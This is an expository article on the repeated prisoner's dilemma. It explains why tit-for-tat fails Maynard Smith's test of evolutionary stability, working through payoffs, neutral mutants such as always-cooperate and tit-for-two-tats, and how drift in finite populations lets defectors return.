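# Why tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable

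## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the claim that tit-for-tat is stable

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Biologists and social scientists use the game to study how cooperation can last among individuals who are unrelated and answer to no common authority. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton argued that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if the same two players are likely enough to meet again, meaning that no other strategy can invade a population in which everyone plays it. Their mathematics was right, but it shows only that no rival earns more than tit-for-tat in such a population. Some rivals earn exactly as much, so tit-for-tat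 fails the standard test of evolutionary stability.

### A single round

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

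Silence is the cooperative move here and confession is defection. Four letters stand for what one player can earn in a round, and Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, attaches these numbers to them:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

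The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator, rather than 3 by cooperating, and 1 by defecting against a defector, rather than 0. So both players defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

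Axelrod adds the condition 2R > T + S for the repeated game. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating. With these payoffs, taking turns would give each player an average of 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

In biology the payoffs stand for reproductive success. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), the biologist John Maynard Smith thought this made game theory easier to apply to animals than to people. An analyst of human conflict has to find a way to put money, injury and death on one scale of preference, whereas outcomes for animals can be measured by their contribution to reproductive success. Payoffs also determine how a population changes, because strategies that earn more leave more copies of themselves, even if no animal reasons about the game.

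### Repetition and the payoff table

Repeating the game gives players no reason to cooperate if both know how many rounds there will be. In the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate because the partner has no later round in which to respond. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the next-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The standard model therefore has no fixed number of rounds. After each round, another follows with probability w. At w = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average, and neither player ever knows that a round is the last.

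A payoff in the second round counts only if the second round happens, so it enters the expected total with weight w, a payoff in the third round with weight w², and so on. A player who earns x in every round expects

x + wx + w²x + … = x/(1 − w),

which is 10x at w = 0.9. One can also read w as a discount on future payoffs, as Axelrod often does, and the arithmetic stays the same. John Nash had already pointed out this equivalence in comments on a draft of Flood's report, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

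In the model, players remember their past interactions with each partner, but they cannot make binding promises, walk away, or find out how a partner treated anyone else. They always make the move they intended and see their partner's move correctly. Much of the argument about stability depends on the assumption that they make no mistakes.

Two other strategies are enough to set up the problem. A player using always-cooperate (ALLC) cooperates in every round, and a player using always-defect (ALLD) defects in every round, regardless of what the partner does. V(A, B) is the expected total payoff to a player using strategy A against a partner using strategy B.

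Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in the first round and then copy each other's cooperation until the game ends, so each earns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator also cooperate in every round and earn 30 each, as do two unconditional cooperators. Two unconditional defectors each earn 1 a round, or 10 in total. When a defector meets an unconditional cooperator, the defector earns 5 a round, or 50 in total, and the cooperator earns nothing.

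Only the pairing of tit-for-tat with always-defect changes course along the way. The defector collects T in the first round. From the second round on the tit-for-tat player defects too, and both get P:

V(ALLD, TFT) = T + wP/(1 − w) = 5 + 9 = 14

V(TFT, ALLD) = S + wP/(1 − w) = 0 + 9 = 9

| Player's strategy | Partner plays TFT | Partner plays ALLC | Partner plays ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
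| **ALLC** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **ALLD** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in these pairings, and it loses to a defector 9 to 14. It does well overall because it earns the full 30 points with any partner that cooperates and loses by only a little to any that doesn't.

### What stability requires

Suppose nearly everyone in a large population uses one strategy, I (the resident), and a few individuals use another, J (the mutant). Individuals meet at random. Will the mutants spread? Maynard Smith called I an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every alternative J either

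V(I, I) > V(J, I)

or

V(I, I) = V(J, I) and V(I, J) > V(J, J).

For a strategy to be evolutionarily stable, a resident must earn more than a mutant does against residents, who are almost everyone's partners. If the two earn the same against residents, the resident must earn more than the mutant in the rare encounters with mutants. Maynard Smith began with only the first condition, and added the second to deal with ties. He wrote that when there is a tie, the resident strategy is an equilibrium but "need not be stable".

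Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, show where the two parts of the definition come from. Let ε be the mutants' share of the population, and let each type grow in proportion to its payoff. The mutants' share then changes at the rate

ε(1 − ε) × { (1 − ε)[V(J, I) − V(I, I)] + ε[V(J, J) − V(I, J)] }.

The bracket weighted by 1 − ε compares how mutants and residents do against a resident, and the bracket weighted by ε compares how they do against a mutant. If mutants are one percent of the population, the first comparison counts 99 times as much as the second. When mutants are rare enough, the first comparison determines which type does better unless it is exactly zero. In that case the second comparison determines it, however rarely mutants meet.

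Evolutionary stability is different from two weaker notions, the first of which is Nash equilibrium. A strategy I is in Nash equilibrium with itself if V(I, I) ≥ V(J, I) for every J, so that nobody gains by being the only one to switch. If the two payoffs are equal, the definition places no condition on how I and J do against J. For example, in one game two players earn 1 each if both choose B and nothing otherwise. If everyone chooses A, a lone B player earns nothing, like everyone else, so A is in equilibrium with itself. But when two B players meet, they earn 1 each while the A players earn 0, and B spreads.

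Neutral stability is a stronger condition than Nash and a weaker one than ESS. It excludes cases like the previous one because, if a mutant does as well as the resident against residents, the resident must do at least as well as the mutant against mutants. The two may also tie against mutants, in which case both brackets in the growth formula are zero and selection neither increases nor decreases the mutants' share of the population.

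| | Against residents | After a tie, against mutants |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | V(I, I) ≥ V(J, I) | no condition |
| **Neutrally stable** | V(I, I) ≥ V(J, I) | V(I, J) ≥ V(J, J) |
| **ESS** | V(I, I) ≥ V(J, I) | V(I, J) > V(J, J) |

Every ESS is neutrally stable, and every neutrally stable strategy is in Nash equilibrium with itself. The reverse does not hold in either case.

Of the three strategies in the payoff table, always-defect passes the strict test, because in a population of defectors a defector earns 10, a tit-for-tat player earns 9, and an unconditional cooperator earns 0. Always-cooperate fails even the Nash condition, because in a population of unconditional cooperators a defector earns 50 and a cooperator earns 30.

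### Axelrod and Hamilton's claim

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran, the first with fourteen entries and the second with sixty-two. It was the simplest program submitted to the first. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) rebuilt the second tournament from the surviving code and got the same winner, but also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat. That is a good reason to want a result that does not depend on which programs enter.

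The 1981 article, which Axelrod later revised as a chapter of his book, offered such a result as the last step in an account of how cooperation evolves. The account starts with a population of defectors. A lone tit-for-tat player does badly there, with 9 against the defectors' 10. A small cluster can do better. If a share p of its members' encounters are with each other, they average 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 once p is above 1/21, a little under five percent. Defectors cannot repeat the trick on a population of tit-for-tat players, because they earn 14 from the residents and 10 from each other, and the residents earn 30. Axelrod compared this asymmetry to a ratchet. For the ratchet to hold, tit-for-tat has to be safe from every possible strategy once it is established, and Axelrod and Hamilton claimed that it is evolutionarily stable if and only if w is large enough:

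w ≥ max[(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)].

This can be checked against every strategy, even though there are infinitely many, because tit-for-tat responds only to the other player's last move. That player is always in one of two situations, with tit-for-tat about to either cooperate or defect, and earlier history makes no difference to what can happen from there. At least one best reply to tit-for-tat therefore makes the same choice every time the same situation comes up, which leaves very few patterns of play to examine.

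A player who always cooperates when a tit-for-tat partner is about to cooperate keeps the partner cooperating and earns R every round, or R/(1 − w) in total. A player who defects instead earns T and then faces a partner who is about to defect. If the player keeps defecting from then on, the strategy is always-defect. If the player cooperates, it earns S for that round, after which the partner cooperates again and the player can defect again, so the player alternates between defection and cooperation.

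Always-defect gains nothing over cooperation if

T + wP/(1 − w) ≤ R/(1 − w).

Multiplying through by 1 − w and rearranging gives w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/4, or 1/2.

The alternating player earns T, S, T, S and so on, a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²), and gains nothing if

(T + wS)/(1 − w²) ≤ R/(1 − w).

Multiplying by 1 − w² gives T + wS ≤ R + wR, so w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Defecting on a cooperating partner gains T − R = 2 now, and cooperating again to make up for it loses R − S = 3 in the next round, if there is one. The expected loss, 3w, exceeds the gain when w is more than 2/3.

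Both inequalities have to hold, so the threshold is the larger number, 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, always-defect can't invade tit-for-tat, but the alternating player can. At w = 0.6, for example, tit-for-tat players earn 7.5 with each other. Against them, always-defect earns only 6.5, but alternation earns about 7.8.

At w = 0.9, well above the threshold, always-defect earns 14 against tit-for-tat, alternation earns about 26.3, and tit-for-tat earns 30. Even a player who defects only in the first round gets 5, then 0, then 3 a round, for a total of 29.3. Any player who ever defects against tit-for-tat earns less than 30, and no strategy earns more than 30.

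### A tie with always-cooperate

The derivation shows that V(TFT, TFT) ≥ V(J, TFT) for every strategy J. This is the Nash condition. In his book, Axelrod calls it "collective stability" and says in a note that it amounts to a strategy being in Nash equilibrium with itself. By his definition, a mutant invades only if it earns more against a resident than residents earn against each other, so a mutant that earns the same does not count as an invader, whatever happens to it later.

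Axelrod knew that Maynard Smith's definition was different. He said he had chosen his own to simplify the proofs, and that the two are equivalent for nice strategies, those that are never the first to defect. That is true only if "evolutionarily stable" allows ties. Under Maynard Smith's strict inequality, a resident strategy is not stable if a mutant does as well as it does against both residents and mutants. The threshold on w does not rule out such ties, because raising w makes defection less profitable but strategies that never defect on each other earn the same payoff at any w.

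Axelrod came close to identifying this problem elsewhere in his notes. He remarked that maintaining the ability to retaliate might lower a player's score, in which case the player might do better to give it up when nearly everyone else is nice. Unconditional cooperators would then score higher than tit-for-tat players in a tit-for-tat population. But tit-for-tat fails to meet the strict definition even if maintaining that ability doesn't lower the score. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of research on the game, accepts the threshold and the conclusion that no single mutant does better than tit-for-tat, but points out that an unconditional cooperator does just as well.

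In the payoff table, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate both earn 30 against a tit-for-tat partner, so tit-for-tat can be an ESS only if it earns more than always-cooperate against an always-cooperate partner. Both earn 30 there too, so tit-for-tat is not an ESS. Both brackets in the growth formula are therefore zero, and they stay at zero no matter how many always-cooperate players replace tit-for-tat players.

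## Why a tit-for-tat population cannot tell cooperators apart

Tit-for-tat ties with every other nice strategy, just as it ties with always-cooperate. Nice strategies differ only in what they do after a defection, and in a population of nice players nobody defects. Players with very different plans for dealing with a defector therefore make the same moves and earn the same payoffs.

### One history out of many

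In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines it as a function that assigns a move to every possible history of both players' moves. Players who follow a fixed plan can work out their own past moves from their partner's, so the plan only needs an entry for each sequence of moves the partner might have made. It needs one entry for the first round, two for the second, four for the third, and 1,023 for the first ten rounds combined.

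Two tit-for-tat players use only ten of these entries, one per round, because each has always seen the other cooperate. They never use the other 1,013, which cover what to do after a defection in round three, after defections in rounds two and six, and so on.

The table below shows a tit-for-tat player against four partners over ten rounds. Two of the partners use strategies not yet introduced. Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) cooperates unless the partner has defected twice in a row. Grim trigger (GRIM) cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

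| Partner's strategy | Tit-for-tat player's moves | Partner's moves |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | C C C C C C C C C C | C C C C C C C C C C |
| **ALLC** | C C C C C C C C C C | C C C C C C C C C C |
| **TF2T** | C C C C C C C C C C | C C C C C C C C C C |
| **GRIM** | C C C C C C C C C C | C C C C C C C C C C |

The four records are identical, and more rounds would not change that. To see that the strategies really are different, suppose each of them faces a partner who defects in rounds four and five, whatever happens, and cooperates in all the others:

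| Strategy | Moves against a partner who defects in rounds 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| **ALLC** | C C C C C C C C C C |
| **TF2T** | C C C C C D C C C C |
| **TFT** | C C C C D D C C C C |
| **GRIM** | C C C C D D D D D D |

Two defections are enough to tell all four strategies apart. But a tit-for-tat player never defects first, so it cannot distinguish one nice strategy from another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

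Defecting to find out a partner's strategy would also be a gamble. If a player defects once on a cooperating partner and then returns to cooperating, its expected total from the defection onward is 29.3 against tit-for-tat, compared with 30 if it had kept cooperating. The total is 32 against always-cooperate or tit-for-two-tats, since neither retaliates after a single defection. Against grim trigger, the player can get at most 14, by defecting in every later round too.

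The tie follows directly. If J is any nice strategy, then

V(TFT, TFT) = V(J, TFT) = V(TFT, J) = V(J, J) = 30.

The strict inequality in each part of the ESS condition then reads 30 > 30, so tit-for-tat fails both parts against every nice rival.

### Selten and Hammerstein's example

The economist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein raised this objection in 1984, three years after Axelrod and Hamilton's article, using tit-for-two-tats as their example. If some players in a tit-for-tat population switch to it, everyone still cooperates and earns the same score, so selection does not remove the newcomers.

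It was a well-chosen example. Always-cooperate is easy to dismiss as a strategy too gullible to matter. Tit-for-two-tats does retaliate, only later. A player who always defects against it earns 5 in each of the first two rounds and 1 a round after that:

V(ALLD, TF2T) = T + wT + w²P/(1 − w) = 5 + 4.5 + 8.1 = 17.6

Against tit-for-two-tats, an unconditional defector earns much less than the 30 that tit-for-two-tats players earn with each other, so a population of them could also keep out unconditional defectors. The objection to tit-for-tat's stability therefore doesn't depend on a mutant that is helpless against defection.

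Game theorists call tit-for-two-tats a neutral mutant of tit-for-tat because it behaves exactly like the resident strategy as long as only those two are present. Every other nice strategy is also a neutral mutant. Even in a game of at most ten rounds, a designer could fill each of the 1,013 unused entries with either move and still have a nice strategy. That gives 2¹⁰¹³ strategies, a number with 305 digits, all of which score the same as tit-for-tat in a tit-for-tat population.

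### Why no pure strategy escapes

Tit-for-tat is not unusually careless in this respect. The same argument works against any pure strategy, meaning any strategy that leaves nothing to chance.

Take a pure strategy S and a population in which everyone uses it. All the players open with the same move, so none of them ever meets a partner who opens with the other one. Now change a single entry in the plan. Let S′ be the strategy that agrees with S in every situation but one: if the partner opened with the other move, S′ does the opposite of S in round two. S′ opens just as S does, so the altered entry stays unused when S′ meets S and when S′ meets S′. All these pairings produce the same moves as two S players do, and hence

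V(S, S) = V(S′, S) = V(S, S′) = V(S′, S′).

S fails the ESS condition by a tie, just as tit-for-tat does. The proof doesn't depend on the payoffs and requires only that a second round is possible. It also applies to always-defect, even though always-defect passed the strict test against tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. The neutral mutant in this case defects in every round, except that it cooperates in round two if its partner cooperated in round one. No partner does so in a population of defectors, so both types earn 10.

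In a 1998 article on evolutionary equilibria, Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak extended the conclusion to populations that mix a finite number of pure strategies. Each pairing of two pure strategies produces one history, so a finite mixture produces a finite number of histories and leaves infinitely many unused. The argument does not apply to strategies that randomise in every round, because then every history has some chance of occurring.

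Later work treats the result as settled. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* credits it to Selten and Hammerstein, and *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) adds that the game has no evolutionarily stable strategy but many neutrally stable ones. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum reached a similar conclusion in a different way in 1987, using a third strategy that breaks the tie.

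### Where neutral mutants come from

The proof shows that neutral mutants exist in theory, but it gives no reason to expect anyone in a real population to adopt one. Bendor and Swistak offered two reasons.

In a population where everyone cooperates, tit-for-tat players never use their capacity to retaliate, so it may deteriorate. Some might become harder to provoke, for example by turning into generous tit-for-tat players, who always return cooperation but randomly let some defections pass. This change would not affect anyone's behaviour while everyone cooperates, so the remaining tit-for-tat players could not detect it or stop it.

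Bendor and Swistak gave this as a plausible possibility but had no measurements to support it. Simulations show a similar trend. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) let populations evolve in a simplified prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation typically ended after drift had made the reciprocators too lenient. His mutants were new strategies drawn at random, so leniency accumulated without anything in the model that corresponds to a capacity wearing out. Such decay would add to this tendency.

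The mechanism also appears when partners never meet twice, as in the model in *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022). Each player sees only a tag, 1 or 0, that records the current partner's standing. A discriminating player cooperates with partners tagged 1 and defects on those tagged 0, so if everyone's tag is 1, it makes the same moves as a player who cooperates with everybody. Odouard and Price conclude that a population with a single strategy can become so homogeneous that its members are unprepared for new threats.

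Bendor and Swistak also thought it likely that neutral mutants often enter populations when newcomers try to imitate the locals but settle on the wrong rule. A strategy in a one-shot game is just a move, so anyone who sees it can copy it, but in a repeated game people see only the moves and have to guess the rule behind them. A newcomer to a tit-for-tat population sees only cooperation, which fits tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, grim trigger and countless other rules.

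Experiments with human players give this account some support, because researchers have the same trouble as the newcomer in telling strategies apart. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) describes two analyses of the same experimental data. One estimated that 55 percent of the participants played tit-for-tat. The other estimated that 90 percent played versions of a partly random strategy called semi-grim, which cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and randomises after anything else. The results depended on which strategies the analysts had considered.

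Romero and Rosokha then ran an experiment in which participants wrote down their rules, so their actual strategies were known. When they applied the second method to the resulting moves, it identified semi-grim as one of the most popular strategies, although no participant had written it. An imitator who has seen only cooperation has less evidence than these trained analysts, who had complete records that included defections.

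Decay and mistaken imitation would produce different mutants. Decay makes rules more lenient, while a mistaken imitator could just as easily adopt a harsher rule than tit-for-tat, such as grim trigger. That would not make the population more vulnerable to unconditional defectors, because always-defect earns 14 against grim trigger, the same as against tit-for-tat. Imitation therefore explains why a population's rules would become more varied, but explaining why they would become more lenient on average requires a further reason, such as decay or the fact that unconditional cooperation is the simplest guess.

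### What the tie depends on

The model assumes that players never make mistakes, that maintaining a conditional rule does not lower a player's payoff, and that any strategy may appear. The result depends more on some of these assumptions than on others.

The tie disappears once players can make mistakes. If every move has some chance of going wrong, every history of play sometimes occurs, and strategies that respond to it differently will earn different amounts. These differences do not necessarily favor tit-for-tat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if one of two tit-for-tat players defected once, the other would do better as an unconditional cooperator. With the payoffs used here, retaliating starts an alternation of 5, 0, 5, 0, worth about 26.3 from that round on, while letting the defection pass restores cooperation and is worth 30. This weakness does not reduce tit-for-tat's payoff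 as long as nobody makes a mistake. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if mistakes are always possible, provided it is the best reply to itself after every sequence of moves. The payoffs above show that tit-for-tat does not meet this condition.

The tie also breaks in favor of always-cooperate if keeping a conditional rule lowers a player's payoff. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) treats strategies as finite automata, simple machines whose internal state sets their move and whose next state depends on the partner's move. Always-cooperate needs one state. Tit-for-tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting, though the defecting state is never used in a tit-for-tat population. If each state subtracts k from the payoff per round, then against a tit-for-tat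 partner a tit-for-tat player averages 3 − 2k a round and an unconditional cooperator averages 3 − k. At k = 0.01, these averages are 2.98 and 2.99. For any k above zero, always-cooperate does strictly better, so tit-for-tat is no longer even in Nash equilibrium with itself. Axelrod raised this possibility in his notes.

With the same penalty for extra states, the general theorem that the game has no evolutionarily stable strategy no longer holds, because always-defect becomes the one evolutionarily stable strategy. Always-defect uses a single state, and any mutant that would otherwise be neutral against it needs at least one more, which lowers its payoff.

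Cooperative strategies have no such protection, even if they use all their states. Schlag's *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (1993) discusses a two-state strategy called Tat for Tit. Two players who use it both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, so they use both states and neither gains by dropping one. But they never use the instruction to go back to defecting if the partner stops cooperating. A player can leave it out without changing the number of states or the payoff. Schlag calls such variants "toothless" look-a-likes and shows that always-defect is the only equilibrium strategy without any.

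Van Veelen and García point out that the mutants become almost neutral when the cost is close to zero. Their simulated populations then still move among strategies with different levels of cooperation instead of settling on defection.

The general theorem requires a large set of strategies, because for each strategy S the set must also include the altered version S′. Tit-for-tat ties with other strategies even in a small set. If players remember only the last round, open with cooperation and never randomise, there are sixteen possible rules, since a rule assigns one of two moves to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Eight of them prescribe cooperation after mutual cooperation, including tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and grim trigger. These eight always cooperate with one another, so they all tie. If players can also forgive at random, infinitely many strategies tie, because the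 probability of cooperating after a defection doesn't affect payoffs when nobody defects.

At w = 0.9, only nice strategies earn the full 30 against tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat is an ESS if and only if the set contains no other nice strategy. This is why *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) can describe tit-for-tat as evolutionarily stable against a defector and soon afterwards refer to its "Achilles' heel", the kinder strategies that can enter by drift.

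## How unconditional cooperators spread by chance and let defectors in

As long as nobody defects, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn the same, so selection does not change their numbers. In a finite population, their numbers still change because reproduction depends partly on luck, which biologists call drift. Drift can make unconditional cooperators so common that a defector earns more than everyone around it, which no defector can do in a population of tit-for-tat players. With the payoffs used here, this happens when unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population.

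### A neutral mutant in a finite population

The Moran process is the standard model of drift. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) applied it to tit-for-tat and always-defect. The population always has N members. At each step one member reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness. The offspring uses its parent's strategy and replaces a randomly chosen member. A generation is N such births. The model also fits social learning, where a "birth" is one person copying another.

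Suppose i of the N members are unconditional cooperators and the rest play tit-for-tat. Everyone earns 30 per partner, so everyone is equally likely to reproduce. The number of unconditional cooperators goes up by one if one of them reproduces and the offspring replaces a tit-for-tat player, which has probability

(i/N) × (N − i)/N.

It goes down by one if a tit-for-tat player reproduces and the offspring replaces an unconditional cooperator, which has probability

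((N − i)/N) × i/N.

The number of unconditional cooperators is as likely to rise as to fall, so it drifts at random. Without further mutations, it stops changing only when it reaches 0 or N, the population size.

If all N members of a population are equally fit, the expected size of a single mutant's lineage stays at 1. The lineage eventually either takes over, with probability ρ, or dies out, so its expected final size is N × ρ + 0 × (1 − ρ). Setting this equal to 1 gives ρ = 1/N. Ancestry gives the same result, because the whole population eventually descends from one of its present members, and each has the same chance of being that ancestor.

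The result does not depend on the details of the Moran process. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, derived it for a broad class of models in which at most one individual changes strategy at a time, individuals only copy strategies already in use, and strategies with higher payoffs tend to spread. In all of these models, if two strategies always get the same payoff, the number of individuals using either one is as likely to rise as to fall.

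### When defection starts to pay

Let a be the share of unconditional cooperators in a population that otherwise plays tit-for-tat, and let a single defector arrive. Everyone else earns R in nearly every round, so with the payoffs worked out earlier for always-defect, the newcomer does better than the others if

aT/(1 − w) + (1 − a)[T + wP/(1 − w)] > R/(1 − w).

Multiplying by 1 − w and collecting the terms in a gives

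a > [R − T(1 − w) − wP] / [w(T − P)].

With the standard payoffs and w = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.6/3.6, or 4/9. The payoff table gives the same threshold. The defector averages 50a + 14(1 − a) = 14 + 36a, which is more than 30 when a is more than 16/36.

Longer relationships raise this threshold. At w = 2/3, where tit-for-tat only just qualifies as an equilibrium, defectors can invade once a quarter of the population cooperates unconditionally. As w approaches 1, the threshold approaches (R − P)/(T − P), or one half, so defectors can invade a population with a majority of unconditional cooperators however long partners stay together.

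In a population of 100, 45 is the smallest whole number above 4/9 of the total. (An exact count gives 44, because the other players lose a little by meeting the defector and nobody plays against themselves.) If p is the probability that one mutant's descendants reach 45 before dying out, the fair-game argument gives 45p = 1, so p = 1/45.

Suppose one birth in a thousand in a tit-for-tat population of 100 produces an unconditional cooperator. One such mutant then appears about every ten generations, and one in 45 of them founds a line that reaches 45 copies, so the wait for a successful mutant is about 450 generations. Its line then takes only about 26 generations to reach 45 copies, so most of the time is spent waiting for a mutant whose line does not die out.

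A larger population does not make the wait much longer. The number of unconditional cooperators needed to reach the threshold grows with N, which lowers each mutant's chance, but the number of mutants per generation also grows with N. These effects cancel, so a mutant whose descendants reach the threshold appears about once every 4/(9μ) generations, where μ is the mutation rate per birth. The descendants do take longer to reach the threshold in a larger population. In a population of 10,000 they would take thousands of generations, so new mutants would add to their number and the increase would be partly due to mutation rather than drift.

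### How defectors hold unconditional cooperators back

The calculation so far assumes that there are no defectors while unconditional cooperators spread. If defectors make up a share d of the population, tit-for-tat players earn 9d more on average than unconditional cooperators, because they earn 9 against a defector instead of 0.

This advantage is small if defectors are rare and quickly disappear. A defector born into a tit-for-tat population earns 14 while the others earn 30, and its line lasts little more than a generation on average. Suppose one birth in a thousand also produces a defector. A population of 100 would then contain 0.19 defectors on average, which lowers the payoff of always-cooperate relative to tit-for-tat by about 0.06 percent. In a population of that size, chance outweighs any payoff difference much below one percent.

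The pressure against unconditional cooperators grows as they spread, because defectors then earn more and last longer. When 40 percent of the population cooperates unconditionally, the same supply of mutants keeps almost two defectors in the population on average, and always-cooperate falls behind tit-for-tat by nearly 0.6 percent. Drift can still carry always-cooperate over the threshold, but less easily than the figure of 1/45 suggests. If defectors never disappeared, the pressure would be constant.

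*Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations* examined the same three strategies and found some support for the conjecture that selection removes unconditional cooperators so quickly that they can be ignored. That is reasonable for a population with many defectors. But once the defectors are gone, selection no longer removes unconditional cooperators, so a study of how long tit-for-tat lasts has to include them.

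### Recovery or collapse

Once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, defectors can spread but may not take over. Their high payoff depends on unconditional cooperators, whose numbers fall as defectors spread. If the unconditional cooperators disappear while enough tit-for-tat players remain, the defectors lose.

With only tit-for-tat and always-defect left, a share x of tit-for-tat players is enough if

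30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x),

which means x > 1/17, or just under six percent. Nowak and colleagues call this value the invasion barrier. (It is slightly higher than the 1/21 that Axelrod's cluster needed, because the defectors here also meet tit-for-tat players and profit from them.)

The standard equation for large populations, in which each strategy grows according to how its payoff compares with the average, shows who wins. Let c, t and d be the shares of ALLC, TFT and ALLD. The ratio u = c/t then shrinks at the rate 9d, and the ratio v = d/t grows at the rate d + 20c − 16t. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and the solutions are the curves

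v = 16 − 2u + K/u^(1/9),

where the constant K depends on the starting point. As unconditional cooperators die out, u falls towards 0. If K is positive, v then grows without limit and defectors take over. If K is negative, v returns to 0 before u gets there, so the defectors die out and some unconditional cooperators survive. The boundary is K = 0, and tit-for-tat recovers if

16t > d + 2c.

Without unconditional cooperators this is the 1/17 barrier again. When the first few defectors arrive, d is close to 0 and the condition becomes t > c/8. Unconditional cooperators must therefore make up more than 8/9 of the population before a small number of defectors can take it over. Between 4/9 and 8/9, defectors invade, prosper for a while and then disappear:

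| Unconditional cooperators when the first defectors arrive | Highest share of defectors | Unconditional cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 3% | 38% |
| **60%** | 21% | 26% |
| **70%** | 51% | 11% |
| **80%** | 79% | under 1% |
| **90%** | 100% | none |

Whenever the population recovers, unconditional cooperators end up below 4/9 of the population, and the later the defectors arrive, the fewer unconditional cooperators remain. Defectors that spread but fail to take over therefore leave the population better protected against defection than before.

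Chance has a large effect in a population of 100. A lone defector often dies out even when it earns more than anyone else, but defection can also take over where the equation predicts that tit-for-tat will recover. In the 80 percent case, tit-for-tat falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent before it recovers. A short run of bad luck could bring those 15 individuals below the barrier.

### The cycle from defection to cooperation and back

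A takeover by defectors need not be permanent. Nowak and colleagues found that selection can favour a single tit-for-tat player replacing a population of defectors, even though that player earns less than the defectors at first. They say selection favours a mutant if its probability of taking over is above 1/N, where N is the population size. If payoffs have only a weak effect on fitness and the population is large, selection favours tit-for-tat when the invasion barrier is below 1/3. Here the barrier is 1/17, and with weak selection any population of four or more is large enough.

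To see where a population spends its time in the long run, one can use a method from Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*. If mutations are rare enough, one mutant's line either takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears, so nearly all the time everyone uses the same strategy. The chance of moving from one such state to another is the mutation rate times the probability that a single mutant takes over. These are the probabilities for a population of 100, with fitness equal to the average payoff:

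| Resident | Mutant | Chance that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | ALLC | 0.01 |
| **TFT** | ALLD | practically 0 |
| **ALLC** | TFT | 0.01 |
| **ALLC** | ALLD | 0.41 |
| **ALLD** | TFT | 0.042 |
| **ALLD** | ALLC | 0 |

Defectors almost always take over a tit-for-tat population in two steps. Unconditional cooperators first replace tit-for-tat players by drift, and defectors then quickly replace the cooperators. The defectors remain until a tit-for-tat mutant happens to take over by chance, and the cycle starts again. If all mutations are equally likely, the population consists of tit-for-tat players just under 80 percent of the time, defectors about 19 percent and unconditional cooperators about 2 percent. Tit-for-tat is the most common strategy, despite being repeatedly lost, because drift away from it is slow.

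*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes the same sequence in a population of 100 whose players sometimes make mistakes. If the other 99 players are defectors, a single tit-for-tat player takes over with probability 0.013, only slightly higher than the probability for a neutral mutant.

These proportions depend heavily on the population size, N. In the same calculation with 1,000 players instead of 100, the population spends more than half its time in all-out defection. The chance that a given mutant displaces tit-for-tat through drift falls only in proportion to 1/N. For tit-for-tat to return, it has to grow from one copy to about six percent of the population while selection works against it, and the chance of that falls exponentially with N. With 10,000 players it would have to reach 600 copies, and a population of defectors would practically never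 escape defection.

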